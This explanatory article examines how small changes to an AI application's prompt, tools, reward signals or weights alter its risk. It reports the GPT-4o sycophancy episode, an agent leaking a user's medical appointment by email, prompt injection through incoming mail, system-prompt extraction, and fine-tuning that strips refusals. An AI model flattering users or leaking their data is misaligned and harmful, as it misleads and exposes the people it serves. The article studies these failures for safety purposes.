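# How small changes to the model, prompt, policy, retrieval or tools of an AI application change its risk

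## The layers of an AI application and what its risk profile is

An AI application is software that uses a language model to do a job, such as answering customers' questions, summarising medical notes or writing code. The model is a neural network that takes in text, split into short units called tokens, and repeatedly predicts the next token until it has produced an answer. Developers write standing instructions for the model, put filters before and after it, connect it to documents and other software, and choose the settings it runs under. Each part can change without the others, often by a single line or setting. Such a change can alter which harms the application causes, how often they occur and how severe they are, even if the model stays the same.

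An AI application's layers are the parts that can be changed separately: the model, prompt, policy, retrieval, tools and runtime settings. Its configuration is the exact set of versions of all six running together at one time. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) include much the same parts in the system, along with its human operators. They say the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an application that has permission to write to a database.

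### One request through a support assistant

Suppose an online shop for kitchen appliances runs a support assistant. A customer writes in the chat that her new kettle arrived with a cracked lid and she wants her money back.

The harness (everything around the model that determines what it sees, remembers and can do) first puts the system prompt in front of her message, and the model receives both. The system prompt contains the application's standing instructions, which in the shop's case are a page on tone, refund limits and when to call in a human. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) describes the same step in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions), where the application combines the instructions and the user's query into one prompt and sends it to the model. The application developer writes the system prompt and can change it in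 minutes.

A search step then fetches the shop's returns page and the manufacturer's warranty leaflet, and the harness adds both to the input. Answering with fetched documents is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The developer decides which sources the search covers, but the shop's legal team and the kettle manufacturer wrote the documents. If the search also covers product reviews or old support tickets, the input can include text written by any customer who submitted one.

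The model now processes all of this and produces a request to refund the order instead of a reply. The model provider trained the model and controls its versions. The developer picks a version and sets the runtime settings, such as how much reasoning the model does before it answers and how much of the conversation the harness keeps. But providers retire commercial models on published schedules, and their customers must move to a successor or lose access (Xu and Wu, 2026, *What Aggregate Scores Miss*).

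The policy layer consists of the rules on what the application may say or do, and the classifiers, filters and permissions that enforce them. Before the application pays the proposed refund, a guardrail, which is a separate classifier or filter, checks that the order belongs to the customer and that the amount is under the limit. The developer sets these rules, but the classifier may come from a supplier who updates it on its own schedule.

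If the check passes, the harness calls the refund tool, a function that the shop's payment company runs. As the tool vendor, that company can change what the function does, what it returns, and the short description the model uses to decide when to call it. The harness adds the tool's result to the model's input for another round. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop and notes that the Model Context Protocol, a recent standard for connecting tools, has made it easy to add tools that interact in ways developers struggle to foresee. In the last round, the model writes a reply, a second guardrail checks it for other customers' personal details, and the customer reads that her refund is on its way.

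The model provider, the application developer, the tool vendor and the people who wrote the documents all shaped that reply. *Article 3*, the European Commission's page of definitions from the EU's AI Act, names some of these roles. A "provider" develops a model or system and puts it on the market, a "downstream provider" integrates a model into a system, and a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. None of the 68 definitions names the tool vendor or the person who wrote the warranty leaflet, and either can change what the customer is told without telling the shop.

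### The risk profile

The AI Act defines risk as the probability that a harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has nearly the same definition. A risk profile gives a developer something to compare before and after a change, which neither definition does on its own. It lists a failure rate and a severity weight for each category of harm, and it applies to a stated configuration and a stated population of users. A developer can also combine the rates into a total, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where r₁ is the share of requests on which the application fails in the first category and w₁ is that category's weight, though the total contains less information than the list.

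For example, suppose the invented shop's developer rewrites the system prompt to make the assistant friendlier, and testers measure three categories before and after the change.

| Category of harm (invented figures) | Severity weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude reply | 1 | 5% | 3% |
| Wrong statement of refund rights | 5 | 3% | 3% |
| Another customer's data disclosed | 20 | 1% | 3% |
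| Plain average | | 3% | 3% |
| Weighted total, per 100 requests | | 40 | 78 |

The average is unchanged, but disclosures have tripled and the weighted total has nearly doubled. The weights are a matter of judgement. If disclosure had a weight of 2, the total would rise only from 22 to 24, which is a good reason to publish the three rows as well as the sum.

Real evaluations show the same spread between categories. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average safety score of 73.2% over ten domains, with a standard deviation of 26 points. Twelve of the twenty models scored 100% in at least one domain, but none did so in all ten. Changes between model generations can be just as uneven. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma models, reports that the third generation became easier to push into harmful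 answers, mostly on cybercrime and misinformation, while the rate for harassment stayed very low. Gemma 4 then had the lowest overall rate of successful attacks in the family, 12.3%, yet 52.8% of misinformation attacks on it still succeeded. The study is weak evidence of a trend across generations, because with three runs per model no difference between two generations could reach statistical significance. The gap between 12.3% and 52.8% within one model is harder to attribute to noise.

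A model's average score can stay nearly flat while its results on individual questions change, and the best measurement of this concerns ability, not safety. Xu and Wu put 900 benchmark questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, changing only the model. They counted a question as reliably changed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test ruled out chance. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average on instruction following rose by 1.9 points, while pass rates reliably rose on 11.3% of the questions and reliably fell on 8.3%. When they shuffled the version labels to see how many such changes chance would produce, they found practically none.

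In their next upgrade, from GPT-5.5 to Sol, instruction following fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but only 0.04 points under loose scoring, which forgives surface formatting. A customer reading a chat reply would probably not notice the formatting errors, but a refund tool that accepts only an exact format would reject the output. Whether such an error should count towards a failure rate therefore depends on what the other layers do with the output.

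Severity needs its own measurement because failures can become milder without becoming rarer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper on training models to give safe answers where they used to refuse outright, grades unsafe answers by how harmful they are. It reports each grade as a share of unsafe answers, which shows how bad failures are when they happen, and as a share of all answers, which shows how often each grade of harm reaches a user. The training moved answers from the more severe grades to the milder ones, which a count of failures alone would miss.

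The population also matters. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) compares safety scores that ignore the user's circumstances with scores that consider them, for users at several levels of vulnerability, and finds that the two differ. NIST notes that an application can also harm people who don't use it. The choice of test questions matters too. In the system card (safety documentation) for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports failure rates on conversations it picked because its existing models handled them badly, and warns that the rates do not represent average traffic. The shop can use such figures to compare two configurations, but not to estimate how many of next week's customers will get a harmful answer.

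### Two changes at once

Components that people design, build and test separately can behave in unexpected ways when they run together. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) calls this a feature interaction and uses call forwarding and call waiting as the standard example. Separate teams of telephone engineers built the two features decades ago. Each worked on its own, but on a busy line they conflicted over what to do with the same incoming call.

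For failure rates there is an exact definition. Let r be the failure rate in one category of harm, followed by two digits that give which of two changes is active: r00 for neither, r10 for the first only, r01 for the second only, r11 for both. The interaction is

r11 − r10 − r01 + r00.

Epidemiologists use the same quantity for pairs of risk factors such as smoking and drinking. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls it the interaction contrast and explains how to interpret it. It can be rearranged as (r11 − r01) − (r10 − r00), which is the effect of the first change when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. Zero means the two effects add up. A positive value means more failures than the separate effects predict, and a negative value means fewer.

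In the shop example, again with invented figures, the developer considers two additions. One lets the assistant read the shop's incoming email, so it can find what a customer wrote last week. The other is a tool that sends email, so it can confirm refunds in writing. Testers run 1,000 requests on each of the four configurations (neither addition, each one alone, and both). A leak means one customer's private details reach somebody else.

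| Leak rate (invented) | Cannot send email | Can send email |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot read incoming email | r00 = 0% | r01 = 0% |
| Can read incoming email | r10 = 0% | r11 = 2% |

When the assistant can only read messages, the guardrail on chat replies catches any details that belong to someone else. When it can only send email, it has nobody else's details to send. When it can do both, it occasionally copies a line from the wrong person's message into a confirmation email, which the guardrail doesn't check. The contrast is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0, or 2 percentage points, so all of the risk comes from the combination, even though each change had passed its own tests with a perfect score. Researchers have measured the same pattern in real updates that were each safe on their own.

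The mechanism is realistic. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent with three tools, one to list events, one to update them and one to send email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, it clashes with a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. This leak needs no attacker, but attackers add to the risk because a stranger can write instructions into an email that the assistant will later process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, passes on the rule that a model handling text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. A shop that followed this rule would never let one assistant both read strangers' email and send email freely, which would rule out the bottom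 right cell of the table.

Small tests can miss an interaction of this size. If the dangerous combination leaks on 2% of requests, a test with 50 requests per configuration will find no leaks from it more than a third of the time. With 1,000 requests, the expected number of leaks is about 20, and finding none would put the true rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

The contrast can also be positive when combining two changes is the safest option. Suppose an assistant misstates refund rights on 6% of requests. A clearer line in the prompt alone lowers this to 4%, a new guardrail alone lowers it to 3%, and both together lower it to 2%. The contrast is 2 − 4 − 3 + 6, or +1 percentage point, because the guardrail cannot catch mistakes that the prompt has already prevented. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* presents both the additive contrast and a multiplicative one, (r11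 × r00) / (r10 × r01), for which 1 means no interaction. Here the multiplicative contrast is exactly 1, because the prompt removes a third of the failures and the guardrail removes half of whatever remains. The additive contrast is still better for assessing an application's risk, because it reflects how many people are harmed and works when rates are zero, whereas the ratio for the email example is zero divided by zero.

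Two changes need four configurations. Ten changes that can each be on or off make 1,024, and nobody tests them all.

### Why a small edit can have a large effect

In ordinary software, developers limit the effects of a change by specifying what each component must do. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a tax program with separate modules for income, deductions and the printed return. Each module's output is either right or wrong for its input, so developers can trace an error to a particular module, and a correct fix never makes the whole program less correct.

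A language model has no such walls inside its input, because each new token depends on all the tokens before it. Suppose the shop's developer adds one line to the system prompt, "Settle the matter in one conversation where possible", because chats have become too long. The line sits in the same text as the refund limit, the warranty leaflet, the tool descriptions and the customer's complaint. It may shorten chats, but it may also make the model quicker to grant refunds or slower to call in a human, since nothing in the system limits its effect to chat length. David C makes the same point about security, writing that a model has no difference between instructions and data, "only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark some passages as data, and providers can train models to give instructions priority, but in his view these methods make a mix-up less likely without creating a boundary.

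Some limits are enforced outside the model. If the harness has no email tool, no wording in the prompt can make the application send an email. Doshi and colleagues propose enforcing rules in the harness too, for instance by blocking all outgoing email once the agent has read private calendar entries. Not every edit matters, either. Even when Xu and Wu replaced the entire model, 54% to 80% of the questions, depending on the benchmark and the upgrade, kept practically the same pass rate, but nobody could have predicted which questions would change.

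A small change to one part of a machine-learning system can change how the rest behaves. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The principle was written for systems that predict something, such as a click, from many input signals. If one signal shifts, the weight that the system gives to all the others may shift too. The same holds for changes to training settings, data selection and "essentially every other possible tweak". Even correcting an inaccurate signal can make predictions worse, because the model may have adjusted to the error. Kästner and colleagues cite an image-captioning system that described a teddy bear in a photograph as sitting on a computer, though the photograph showed no computer. When researchers corrected the list of detected objects by hand, the system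 added a person wearing glasses to the caption, who was not in the photograph either.

In the systems that Sculley and colleagues describe, much of this entanglement comes from training, which fits the model to its inputs and has to be repeated for new ones. With a language model, a sentence in the prompt, a retrieved page or a tool's answer can also change the output on the next request, with no change to the weights. The inputs are now ordinary prose, which outsiders such as a kettle's manufacturer can edit, rather than columns of numbers that engineers controlled. Errors can also do more harm than the badly chosen advertisements of earlier systems, because the shop's assistant can move money.

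## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: separate improvements that combined badly

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and praised them even when that made its answers less honest. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then published a detailed account of how it had trained and tested it.

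### Rollout and rollback

The release began on Thursday 24 April and ended on Friday 25 April, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff watched early usage over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

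When a user asked in jest whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the chatbot answered that it had potential. This example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. More seriously, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI treated this as a safety matter because it could affect people's mental health, make them emotionally over-reliant on the chatbot or encourage risky behaviour. People had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that the company admits it had not made a primary focus. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a harm that affected one user in 10,000 would affect 50,000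 people.

OpenAI's account doesn't include the new wording of the system prompt. Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the rollback. In Pliny's version, the old prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If these texts are genuine, the old prompt and the training had both been pushing the model toward sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes system prompts as easy to modify but more limited in their effect than changes to post-training, so rewording the prompt could be only a partial fix.

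### Several reward signals in one training run

Post-training turns a model that can continue any text into one that answers people in a particular manner. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and the training process rates them, then adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. Application developers can do some further training, called fine-tuning, but the April update was entirely OpenAI's work.

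The rating combines several reward signals, which are scores for separate qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Developers decide how much weight each signal gets. Adding a signal reduces the relative influence of the existing ones, even if nobody has edited them.

The April update changed the use of feedback, memory and newer data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed to sycophancy once they were combined. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. A 2023 Anthropic study, cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, supports this last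 point. In it, models of human preference often rated well-written sycophantic answers above more accurate ones.

Memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT use earlier conversations in a new one, worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases. But OpenAI has no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

An invented example shows how two harmless additions can produce a harmful result. Suppose a user describes a weak business plan and the model writes two replies. The candid reply points out the main flaw, and scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback. The flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight w and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − w, the combined scores are:

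candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two are equal when 0.7w = 0.2, so w is about 0.29. Training favours the candid reply when w is lower than that and the flattering reply when it is higher.

Now suppose two teams each propose a feedback signal with a weight of 0.2. One signal is based on thumbs ratings and the other on whether the person comes back the next day. For simplicity, assume both signals score the candid reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

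| Signals added (invented figures) | Total feedback weight | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Candid reply's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Either one alone | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | +0.06 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 | −0.08 |

Each team tests its own addition, finds that the candid reply still scores higher, and reports no problem. With both additions, the flattering reply scores higher. If that counts as a failure, the failure rate for this prompt is 0% with neither addition, 0% with either one alone and 100% with both, so the interaction contrast is 100 percentage points. The effects on the scores are additive, but the ranking flips only when their sum exceeds the candid reply's lead, and this creates the interaction. Real training covers many prompts with different break-even points, so the shift would be more gradual.

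The teams could have predicted this if they had recorded the size of the lead as well as the winner. Each addition reduces the initial lead of 0.20 by 0.14, so one addition narrows the lead and two reverse it.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) measured the effect of giving user reactions more weight in training. They trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to answers likely to get a heart emoji, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They then compared the versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

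| Weight on heart reactions | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the two versions trained on hearts. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the 28% rise amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The goodbyes appeared because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and at the highest weight the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly the opposite habit in the April version of GPT-4o, which testers found too eager to keep the conversation going. The kind of distortion seems to depend on what people reward with a particular button, so a test designed around one feedback signal may not work for another.

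Han and colleagues' results make OpenAI's claim about user feedback more credible. But their study varied the strength of a single signal, so it can't confirm that the April changes were harmful only in combination.

### Was it really an interaction?

OpenAI's explanation is provisional, and the company is explaining its own decisions. It also omits the figures needed to show that the changes interacted in the strict sense. The changes "looked beneficial individually", but OpenAI's process had no specific test for sycophancy, so one change could have made the model sycophantic by itself without anyone noticing. Measuring an interaction requires results from four configurations. Outsiders know roughly what happened with all the changes present, but they have no sycophancy scores for any change alone.

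Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation. They report that teams at OpenAI examined the update and traced its sycophancy to a single cause, training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI could decide between the two accounts with an ablation, retraining the model several times with a different change left out each time and measuring sycophancy in every version. Its post-mortem reports no such experiment.

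Part of the problem predated the April update. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as writing that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the model too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the late-March version that OpenAI restored was one of these. The company kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. A rollback is only as safe as the version it restores, and OpenAI had no routine sycophancy test for the March version either.

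### How the update passed review

OpenAI says it normally tests many small adjustments independently, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model before launch. The combined model for this update went through several kinds of review, and only the expert testers noticed that something was wrong.

The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of its launch process. The gap is hard to excuse on technical grounds, because, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out, Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

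OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users seeking harmful output. They also covered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. These evaluations could miss a model that praised a user's bad plan, because the user was not malicious and might never mention a high-stakes topic. OpenAI also measured some other misbehaviour, such as hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch.

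The expert testers talked with the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. If they are right, the experts had identified the problem by name before launch.

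In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their behaviour with everyone else's. Users with the new version preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But an A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage is a poor check on a model trained partly on thumbs-up ratings. If users approve of flattery during training, they will approve of it in the test too. Han and colleagues found that such measures can agree closely. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the changes their model predicted in the rate of heart reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes among live users. They recommend using the model's score to approve releases only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

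OpenAI then had to weigh good metrics against the unease of some testers, and it decided to release the update. It now calls this "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a commentary on the post-mortem, the developer Simon Willison considers it the biggest mistake of the episode. The right choice was less obvious beforehand than it looks now, since OpenAI gives no figures on how often testers had disliked earlier versions that turned out to be fine. Still, the testers' unease deserved more weight than one dissenting result among several, because no other stage of the review tested for what they had noticed.

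### The reforms and what came of them

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems, including those with personality and reliability, block a release even when A/B test results are good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The new tests should catch sycophancy in a combined model whichever change causes it, but they won't catch other harms that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI did not promise to investigate how its separately tested changes affect one another.

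There is good evidence that OpenAI adopted the tests. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it graded responses for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward signal in training. By OpenAI's own figures, the score on its offline test, where lower is better, fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. Its early measurements on real traffic showed sycophancy down by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Training against a sycophancy score may also teach the model to avoid flattery only when it would be obvious, a risk that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had described to Goldman.

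Later that month OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" after complaints that it was too formal. It announced the change publicly, called it subtle and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. In April it had released a personality change without testing for sycophancy or announcing the change. By October it had also created a test for emotional reliance, which it used to compare two versions of ChatGPT's default model released less than two months apart.

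Independent testing also favours the newer models. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), a study by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London, put five models through the same escalating delusional conversation and had human raters score the answers for risk and safety. GPT-4o fell into the high-risk group, while GPT-5.2 was among the safest, as 404 Media reported. The two models differ in far more than their sycophancy training, so the result shows an improvement but not which reform produced it.

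Long conversations remain a weakness. When Stanford SPIRALS tested GPT-5.4, delusional behaviour became more common as the model received more of the preceding conversation. The transcripts came from only 18 users, and the researchers warn that even a strong score would not show that a model is clinically safe.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as reported in Telecinco's *OpenAI apaga ChatGPT 4-o, su modelo más polémico por ser 'complaciente'* (2026). It had withdrawn the model once before but brought it back for paying subscribers after users complained.

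The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told all employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

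## Fine-tuning and compression: harmless-looking changes to the model's weights

OpenAI made the GPT-4o update itself, but customers and hobbyists also change models' weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely each next token is. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a developer's own examples. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Developers use both for reasons unrelated to safety, but both can change how often a model refuses harmful requests.

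Suppose the kitchen-appliance shop fine-tunes its assistant on a few thousand old chats in which its best staff helped customers. Each example has a system prompt s, a customer's message u and the answer a that the shop wants. Training searches for a change Δθ to the weights θ that makes those answers as probable as possible:

maximise Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

The sum covers only the shop's examples, so if they include no requests that the model should refuse, nothing in the training keeps its refusals in place. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, explain that developers often prefer fine-tuning to a longer prompt because it adds no cost to each request and often gives better and more stable results.

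Quantization is a simpler change that stores each weight in fewer bits. Models usually use 16 bits per weight, and a 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of sixteen values. If the weights in a small group run from −0.30 to 0.45, the sixteen values lie 0.05 apart, and a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15. Each group also needs extra information about its scale, which brings a common format to 4.5 bits per weight. A model with 8 billion weights then shrinks from 16 GB to 4.5 GB. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command. People usually check whether such a copy is still capable, but assume that it still refuses the same requests.

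### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public datasets of ordinary tasks. Alpaca and Dolly contain written instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct also includes images. Each fine-tuning run was a single pass through one dataset. Before and after fine-tuning, the researchers gave the model 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that got a 5.

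| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ within one model because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Fine-tuning consistently did more damage in the malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning categories than in others. A higher learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights larger, generally increased the damage.

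When Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) repeated the Alpaca experiment with Llama-2 in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, the tuned model followed instructions no better than the original. A developer would have had no reason to release it, so in this respect the experiment is a poor guide to real use.

### How large the effect is on newer models

On newer models the effect ranges from almost nothing to an almost complete loss of refusals. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on plain Alpaca examples, then gave them 520 harmful requests. On a scale where 1 is a clear refusal, the models' average harm scores were between 1.00 and 1.13, close to their scores before training. In Qi and colleagues' test, training on Alpaca had raised Llama-2's score from 1.05 to 1.79, but the questions and the judge were different.

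A medical assistant fared much worse. In *SafeTune* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began answering questions such as how to make illegal substances. Its score on medical exam questions fell slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a developer who tested only medical knowledge would have missed the problem.

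*Skin-Deep* (2026) reports the most extreme figures. It used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. After training on 25 examples that the paper classes as harmless, seven open models complied with 96% to 100% of harmful requests. The test had only 50 prompts, and one of the models had complied with 84% of them before any tuning. But the seven also include Llama-3.1-8B, on which Wang and colleagues' Alpaca examples had almost no effect, so the difference must come from the examples, the training settings or the tests.

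Wang and colleagues have evidence that harmless data does far more damage when it trains a model to answer requests it would originally have refused. *DataRx* (2026) reports that a Mistral model with weak initial safety became substantially less safe even at a cautious learning rate. It suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk by choosing safer models and gentler settings. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that, among downloadable medical models, medical tuning had made UltraMedical safer but Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe. The effect can't currently be summarized in one number, so a developer has to measure it for each tuned model.

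The most obvious defence is to mix harmful requests, paired with refusals, into the training data. For Qi and colleagues' GPT-3.5 model, 500 such examples lowered the harmfulness rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the original 5.5%. Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 such examples to a set of maths problems, which cut the failure rate from 11% to 0.25% on requests similar in style to those examples. But on harmful requests disguised as maths problems, the rate fell only from 22% to 14%, compared with 4% for the untuned model. *AsFT* (2025) also found that the method works only within a narrow range of learning rates.

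Another defence repairs the weights after training. For the medical assistant, one such correction raised refusals from 57.5% to 72.0% and left medical accuracy at 50.0%. In a separate run, the same kind of correction, applied at full strength without calibration, cut refusals to 13.5% and accuracy to 20.7%. A repair also changes the weights, so it needs its own tests.

### When a safety prompt makes a model less safe

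Lyu and colleagues found a simpler defence that uses the prompt, and showed that the prompt and the weights interact strongly. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama-2-7b-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For one version, every training example began with Meta's recommended safety prompt, which asks the model to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe. For the other, the examples had no safety prompt. They then tested both versions on 400 harmful requests, with and without the prompt. The table gives the share of requests whose answers received the worst harm grade, averaged over three training runs.

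| | No safety prompt in use | Safety prompt in use |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.75% | 0.00% |
| Tuned without the safety prompt | 11.00% | 1.08% |
| Tuned with the safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% |

The same prompt has opposite effects on the two tuned models. It lowers the failure rate from 11.00% to 1.08% (9.92 percentage points) if the training examples left it out, and raises it from 6.83% to 18.08% (11.25 points) if they included it. The difference between these two effects, the interaction contrast, is 21.17 points. A developer who had tested the prompt only on the original model, where it removed every failure, would have had no warning of the increase.

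Normal engineering practice leads to the worst of these combinations, because developers usually keep the input format the same in training and in use to avoid a mismatch that can hurt performance. Here a mismatch lowered performance only modestly, from 33.5% of maths problems solved with the safety prompt in both training and use to 30.0% with the prompt only in use. The original model solved 20.3% without the prompt. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend tuning without a safety prompt and adding one afterwards.

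The training formula suggests why this works. Fine-tuning raises the probability of an answer given the system prompt and the user's message. If every example pairs the safety prompt with a helpful solution to a maths problem, the model learns to answer whenever that prompt is present, including when it is used after training. If the examples leave the prompt out, the prompt keeps more of its original link to refusals. Switching to a different safety prompt after training doesn't fully solve the problem, so the learned link between the prompt and answering probably extends beyond the prompt's exact wording. Lyu and colleagues say the mechanism is not yet well understood.

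Tests with other models and data also found that the safety prompt worked better when it had been absent from training, but it did not always increase failures when it had been present. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on the same maths problems, adding the prompt lowered failures from 22.75% to 4.50% if training had left it out, and from 36.25% to 27.00% if training had included it. When Llama-2 was trained on OpenOrca, a general set of instructions, the prompt lowered failures from 36.25% to 2.50% in the version trained without it and raised them from 18.50% to 21.50% in the version trained with it. That increase is small, and the experiment was run only once.

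Given these results, Qi and colleagues' rates might have been lower if a safety prompt had been added only after training. The study used the same system prompt in training and testing, which was a sound way to isolate the effect of tuning but is the less safe arrangement.

The measured failure rate also depended on the test. The model trained and used without a safety prompt failed 0.26% of the time on AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, but 11.00% of the time on Lyu and colleagues' own questions, which they drew from the categories most prone to failure after tuning.

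### Insecure code and unrelated misbehaviour

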